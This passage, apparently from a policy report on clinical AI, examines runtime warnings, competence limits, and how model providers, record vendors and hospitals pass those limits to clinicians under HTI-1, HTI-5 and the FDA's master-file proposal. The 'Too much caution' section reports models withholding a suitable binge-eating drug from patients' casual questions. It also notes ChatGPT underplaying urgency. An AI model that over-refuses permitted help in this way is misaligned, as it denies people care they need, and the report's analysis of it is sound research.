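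A clinician might use citations as a substitute for a warning, but they can make matters worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

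| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI answer | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the AI answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and a wrong answer that appears to have support may be more plausible than one that doesn't. Even so, the drop from 92 to 34.8 percent is large enough to worry a hospital that relies on doctors to check the sources. Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations.

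#### Expressed uncertainty

Wording that expresses doubt can make people rely less on an AI model's answers. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

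The participants were members of the public, so doctors may react differently. If a model hedges right and wrong answers equally, people will rely less on both.

### A worked example with 1,000 cases

The usefulness of a warning depends on how common bad answers are. Suppose clinicians put 1,000 cases to a model, and 80 of them are beyond its competence. A detector with 70 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity flags 56 of those 80 cases and wrongly flags 92 of the other 920.

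| | Beyond competence | Within competence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 56 | 92 | 148 |
| No warning | 24 | 828 | 852 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 56 of the 148 warnings (38 percent) are correct, so a clinician will usually find nothing wrong after a warning and may learn to ignore the next one. Of the 852 cases without a warning, 24 are still beyond the model's competence. The absence of a warning therefore lowers that risk from 8 percent to 2.8 percent but does not eliminate it.

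Better models make this problem harder. If a new model handles all but 10 of the 1,000 cases well, the same detector produces 7 correct warnings and 99 false ones. More than nine in ten warnings are wrong, even though patients are safer. The developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would usually miss more of the bad cases.

Warnings can even increase harm. Suppose that without warnings, clinicians check every answer and catch 40 of the 80 bad ones. Once the hospital introduces warnings, they stop checking answers that have none. If they follow up every warning, they catch 56 bad answers. If they override four in five, as doctors do with drug interaction alerts, they catch about 11. They would have to follow up more than 71 percent of the correct warnings to do better than before. Real clinicians would probably still check some answers without warnings,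 but the hospital needs to measure how often they do so, and how often they follow up warnings, before it can know whether the warnings help.

### Why safety standards rank warnings low

Device manufacturers have to consider other protections before they rely on warnings. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks three kinds of risk control, and Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation has the same order:

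1. Make the design itself safe, so that the danger does not arise.
2. Add protective measures for dangers that remain.
3. Give users information, such as warnings and contraindications, and training where appropriate.

The order reflects how much each control depends on people. A safe design works even when the clinician is tired or new, whereas a warning works only if the clinician notices it, understands it, believes it and has time to act. If each of these four conditions holds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the warning works only about 41 percent of the time.

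A safe design for an insulin product would have a form with a question about pregnancy and software that cannot produce a dose for a pregnant patient. UpDoc's limit on dose changes and its lock after an unplanned symptom are protective measures. A sentence in the instructions advising caution in pregnancy is information.

Some runtime warnings rank higher than others. The Regulation counts alarms as protective measures, so a red pop-up that stops the clinician's work arguably qualifies as one, while a disclaimer at the end of an answer is only information. A manufacturer that could block a dangerous output should therefore do more than add a caution to it, unless blocking would do more harm than good.

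### Forms that a response can take

Developers can design software to respond to a detected problem in at least five ways. The examples in the table are for the pregnant patient with type 1 diabetes.

| Form | Example | Most suitable when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" | Hardly ever, for clinicians | The same for every case |
| Case-specific warning | "Not tested on insulin doses in pregnancy" | The software has found a particular problem | Clinicians can override it |
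| Request for missing data | A question about the week of pregnancy and recent glucose readings | One or two facts would change the answer | Takes time, and the clinician may not know |
| Refusal | No dose for any pregnant patient | Tests show that the model does badly on the topic | Withholds correct answers too |
| Referral to a named human | The telephone number of the obstetric diabetes team on call | The risk is high and an expert is available | The hospital has to keep the details current |

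Models can already attach specific cautions to their advice. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, 541 answers mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for generalised anxiety. All but two warned of dependence, set a time limit or advised against the drug as a first choice. These cautions are textbook medical knowledge, but a warning about the model's own competence requires test results that the model may not have, so the developer would need to supply them.

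A request for missing data has an advantage over a warning because the clinician's reply can improve the answer. The difficulty is choosing what to ask, since a busy clinician might answer only one or two questions. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested three older models on children's hip X-rays. When GPT-4o's answers included requests for more information, they contained three questions on average and as many as six.

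The teaching hospital's data offer some support for referral to a human. Pharmacists who reviewed overridden alerts made a recommendation in only 3.2 percent of cases, but doctors accepted 79.2 percent of those recommendations. This shows that doctors will change a prescription when someone has screened out the unhelpful alerts. The contrast with the 88.2 percent override rate does not prove that doctors prefer people to software, because the pharmacists chose the cases where they had something useful to add.

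The timing of a warning matters as well as its wording. Penda first considered running its checks when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the checks to when the clinician finishes a section of the record. Each response from the tool includes a reason and an action to consider, unlike a warning to "use caution".

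### Objections to runtime warnings

#### Alarm fatigue

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that clinicians who see too many false alarms start to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. This is the best-supported objection to warnings, and a general model that answers thousands of kinds of question could easily produce many of them.

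Penda's experience suggests that the number of alerts matters less than their quality. At the start of Korom and colleagues' study, 45 percent of visits with the tool produced a red alert, and the share fell to 35 percent as clinicians learned to avoid the problems. Penda had adjusted the threshold repeatedly. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs but relaxed them for gaps in the patient's history, because acting on all of those would have required its clinicians to change too much about how they record histories. A hospital could adjust the threshold for competence warnings in the same way and reserve interruptions for problems that could seriously hurt someone.

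#### Silence as reassurance

A clinician may assume an answer is safe because it carries no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of older automated systems, such as those in aviation, overlooked problems that the systems failed to flag. In the worked example, this would affect 24 patients.

Developers can reduce the danger by stating what the software checked, such as the patient's age, pregnancy and kidney function. A list like this is less misleading than a green tick, which a clinician could read as approval of the whole plan. Hospitals can also review a sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many bad cases the detector misses. Neither measure removes the temptation to skip a check when nothing looks wrong. The report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort.

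#### Too much caution

A model that refuses or hedges too often can also harm patients by withholding useful help. Flathers and colleagues found an example in binge-eating disorder, for which the FDA has approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine. When the question was simply what to recommend, models suggested the drug in 92 percent of answers to clinicians but only 18 percent of answers to patients. Some of this caution is sensible, since patients cannot prescribe the drug. But the clinicians' questions were written like medical charts and the patients' were casual and misspelled, so a doctor who types informally might also get an answer that leaves out the drug.

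The harm done by a refusal depends on what other help is available. It is small if an obstetric diabetes team is on call, but in a remote clinic at night, an imperfect answer with a specific warning may be better than a refusal.

Too little caution is also a problem. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 400 real health conversations with patients, not clinicians, from four countries and classed 128 as high-risk. In 56 of those, ChatGPT gave no referral where one was needed or played down the urgency. The researchers selected the 128 for their low safety scores, so the rate of these failures across all 400 conversations is closer to 14 percent than to 44 percent.

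#### Blame for the clinician

A warning can protect the company more than the patient. If every answer includes a caution, the company can argue after an injury that it told the clinician to check, even though a clinician who saw hundreds of identical cautions that week gained nothing from this one. Ignoring a red alert could damage the clinician's defense in court even more, because the clinician had a specific warning and carried on.

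Case-specific warnings put some pressure on the developer too. They are evidence that its software detected the danger, which raises the question of why it answered at all. They also produce records that a hospital or regulator can use. Khan and Saeed interpret the logging duty for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act as covering model versions, outputs and overrides. A hospital could use such records to calculate how many warnings clinicians ignored and how many were right. If only 38 percent were right, as in the worked example, it would be hard to blame a doctor for overriding one without also asking why the developer chose a threshold that produced so many wrong warnings.

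## Who must state the limits and pass them to the clinician

Only someone who knows what the tests covered can write a warning such as "not tested on insulin doses in pregnancy". If a tool runs on a general-purpose model, that person may work two or three companies away from the clinic.

### How a limit gets lost

Suppose a model provider finds in testing that its new model often recommends insulin doses that are too low for the third trimester of pregnancy. A vendor of electronic patient record software has built the model into a tool that reviews treatment plans, and a hospital has bought the tool. The provider, the vendor and the hospital each have to pass the finding on before the clinician can learn of it.

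The provider may publish only an average score that covers hundreds of topics. Neither the EU's AI Act nor US device law explicitly requires the provider to pass on the model's results on medical tests.

If the record vendor does receive the finding, it may decide that the problem doesn't affect its product, because the tool adds a pregnancy guideline to every request. That could be true, but the vendor would need to test the finished tool to know. It might also shorten the finding to "use clinical judgment", without mentioning the third trimester to doctors. OpenAI's warning about Whisper also reached only the developers.

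A hospital committee may read the documents before the purchase, file them, and never ask for new ones when the provider replaces the model.

Information about errors also has to pass from clinicians back to those who state the limits. A clinician who notices several doses that are too low can tell the hospital, but the hospital may not know whether the cause was the model, the vendor's instructions to it or missing data.

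### HTI-1: 31 facts about predictive tools

The US government has regulated one link in this chain, between the record vendor and the hospital. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies patient record software, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. ONC (2024) revised the certification criteria for decision support in its HTI-1 rule.

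Since January 2025, vendors whose certified software offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and intended patients
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
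- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

One group of attributes, "cautioned out-of-scope use", covers the tasks, situations and patients for which the developer advises against using the tool. This is the closest US equivalent of a contraindication for software that isn't a medical device. For example, pregnancy could have been listed in the entry for an insulin tool. HTI-1 also required developers to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

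The rule applies only to tools that vendors supply as part of certified software (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026), so it never covered a chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser. Healthcare Dive reported that vendors had to give access to "a limited set of identified users". A hospital could therefore have all 31 facts while most of its clinicians saw none.

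The attributes also suit narrow tools best. A vendor can easily name the intended patients for a sepsis alert, but for an assistant that answers any question about a patient's record, the accurate entry might be "all patients". That would be as uninformative as the help pages for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

### HTI-5 removes the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. One revision would "fully remove" the requirements for source attributes, which ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* calls AI model cards. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. According to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026), ONC scaled the proposal back considerably, and the final rule removes only 14 criteria. But it still removes the AI requirements, so the 31 attributes and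 the risk management duty end on December 28, 2026.

Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's three main reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), so that figure doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

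A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards were always meant for the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, not for clinicians in the middle of a visit. This is a good reply to ONC's first reason, because if vendors only had to give access to a few identified users, low readership at the bedside is little evidence of whether the cards were useful. ONC's proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The requirement was less than a year old at the time, so there had been very little time to demonstrate any.

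The third reason is even weaker. Many decision-support tools in patient records fall outside device law, so no FDA reviewer examines their stated limits. The nondiscrimination rule concerns unequal treatment of patients, so a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone would not clearly break it.

Vendors that rely on the decision-support exclusion still have some reason to write the information down, because the FDA's guidance on the exclusion recommends disclosing much of it. They can also continue the cards voluntarily. In a statement, the EHR Association (2026), which represents health record vendors, welcomed parts of HTI-5 but did not commit to continuing or dropping the cards.

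Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. A large academic hospital can probably insist on this. A small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, even though it has the fewest people to test the tool.

### The FDA's idea of a master file

For medical devices, the FDA is considering a remedy for an earlier link, between the model provider and the device manufacturer. Its August 2026 discussion paper raises the possibility of a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, which would work in four steps:

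1. The model provider sends the FDA a confidential file about its model.
2. The provider authorises a device manufacturer to refer to the file.
3. The manufacturer cites the file in its own submission for a device.
4. FDA reviewers read the file when they assess the device.

The FDA already uses similar files for drugs. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, explained the idea to MedTech Dive using the example of a company that makes gel capsules. The company may not want to show drug manufacturers its recipe, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule before it can assess the drug.

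Hall Render says a file could contain the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, supported uses, known limitations, failure modes, results on healthcare benchmarks and for patient subgroups, safeguards, update commitments, and whether audit logs are available. This is much closer to what a manufacturer needs than anything in a usage policy.

A file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A model provider that advertised its file as a sign of FDA approval would therefore mislead its customers.

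Confidentiality would help providers take part, but it could keep manufacturers and hospitals from learning the model's limits. The FDA could read the file without the provider having to show it to each manufacturer. If the file recorded poor results for insulin in pregnancy, the reviewer would know, but the manufacturer might not, in which case it could not put the limit in its labeling. The reviewer could ask for more tests on pregnant patients or for an exclusion, but might not be free to explain why. A hospital that uses the model directly, without a device manufacturer, would learn nothing from the file.

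#### Why a model provider might not file

The FDA's paper itself refers to providers' "limited incentive to disclose", according to Innolitics, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Providers have several reasons to hesitate:

- Medical devices are probably a small part of their business.
- A commitment to announce updates would limit how freely they can change their models.
- Some information about a file may become public. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) raised this concern about similar files for drugs.
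- The legal risks that discourage providers from publishing specific limits also apply to a written file.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from changes in method, since the 2025 edition added indicators and rated some companies for the first time. But training data, which a master file would describe, was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

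Innolitics is more optimistic. It argues that openness could help a provider compete, because a manufacturer can get a device cleared more easily if it knows more about the model inside. That seems right when two models perform about equally well. The consultancy also suggests that providers start putting the information in their public model cards. This would serve hospitals better than a master file, because they could read the cards too.

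In the meantime, manufacturers have to rely on contracts. Hall Render recommends that they review their rights to fixed model versions, audits and notice of updates, and plan for what to do if the model fails or changes. According to Covington, the FDA is also asking how manufacturers could detect changes the provider makes on its own.

### The dispute in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and responsibility was one of the disputed points. Groups representing hospitals and clinicians want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate these devices (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). These groups have an interest in the outcome, since their members would otherwise face more of the malpractice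 claims, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

In a press release, the American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, but it does not specify who should state a model's limits and who should pass them to clinicians. Many physicians in the AMA's 2026 survey wanted more clarity about liability.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter gives some indication of what foundation model providers think, because they are among its members and gave feedback, though hospitals and device manufacturers also contributed. The Chamber objects to certifying broad "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks within the intended use. These tests should show where a system performs reliably, where it does not, and what remains uncertain. A manufacturer that published such results would be describing its device's competence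 boundary.

The Chamber also wants the FDA to take qualified human reviewers into account when it assesses how dangerous a wrong output could be. This is reasonable if the reviewer can catch the error. But a company could then present its product as less risky by relying on the clinician's vigilance, which was unreliable even among the doctors with AI training in the Pakistani trial.

Before the paper was published, members of the FDA's advisory committee on generative AI debated at a meeting whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable, according to RAPS. Some doubted that the FDA should be involved, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

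### Guidance for hospitals

Hospitals already have advice on their share of the work. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. It has seven elements:

1. policies and a governance structure for AI
2. patient privacy and transparency
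3. data security
4. continuing checks on quality
5. voluntary, confidential reporting of safety incidents
6. assessment of risk and bias
7. education and training for staff

The parts most useful for written limits are risk assessment, quality checks and training. A hospital that follows them would ask the vendor how it tested the tool and on which patients, check the tool's performance after installation, and teach clinicians when not to use it. Incident reports could alert hospitals to a weakness that each had seen only once.

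The guidance is voluntary and assumes that vendors will answer the hospital's questions. From December 28, federal certification will no longer require health record vendors to do so. Even well-staffed hospitals cannot do everything themselves. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres examine AI tools closely. She considers vendors responsible for supplying products that keep working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening."

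### Who can test, and who knows the patients

The best argument for making developers state the limits is that hospitals often have too few cases to find them. A hospital that treats 20 pregnant patients with type 1 diabetes a year would need 15 years to collect the roughly 300 error-free cases that would show an error rate below 1 percent. A model provider or device manufacturer could collect 300 past cases from many hospitals and test them in weeks. If 500 hospitals each ran the test, they would review 150,000 cases in total to answer the same question.

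Developers also know which version is running and can correct the fault. A hospital can usually only stop using the tool.

Hospitals know about local conditions that developers may not. Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, told the FDA's committee that "local governance is probably the most important thing". A tool can pass the developer's tests and still fail at a hospital because the hospital's records don't give it the week of pregnancy, its patients are sicker than those in the tests, or nobody is available at night to check a dose.

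Records of actual use can show how often people reverse an AI's decisions. One example is Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, in which a reviewer decides whether to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and that the share rose to 84 percent after human review. Of every 100 requests, people therefore approved 22 of the 38 that the AI had not. These were payment decisions rather than diagnoses, but a hospital could similarly record how often its clinicians reverse a tool's advice, which the developer could not learn from a benchmark.

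The argument from local knowledge is therefore a good reason for hospitals to test as well. It is a poor reason for providers to stay silent, because a hospital can't discover from its own patients what the provider left out of its tests. Each party can state something that the others can't:

| Party | What it is best placed to state | Example for insulin in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | What its tests covered, known weak areas and the model version | The June version often gave doses that were too low in the third trimester |
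| Device manufacturer or record vendor | Limits of the finished product, and the inputs it needs | Do not use without the week of pregnancy and recent glucose readings |
| Hospital | Where the tool works locally, and whom to call instead | Switched off in the maternity unit; call the diabetes team |
| Clinician | Errors seen in use | Three low doses this month, with the details of each case |

A provider could start by naming the patient groups its tests left out. For example, stating that its insulin tests included no pregnant patients would be useful, and the provider could find this out with almost no effort.

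Responsibility for harm could follow the same division. It would be unfair to blame a hospital for not finding the low doses if the provider knew about them and didn't disclose them. A hospital that left the tool running in its maternity unit would be much harder to excuse if the provider had published the problem and the vendor had passed it on. Contracts like OpenAI's healthcare addendum currently put most of the testing on the customer, which has the fewest cases and the least information about the model. A hospital can correct some of this in its next contract negotiation by asking for a written list of the model's weak areas known to the provider, notice before each model change, and a named contact for reporting errors.
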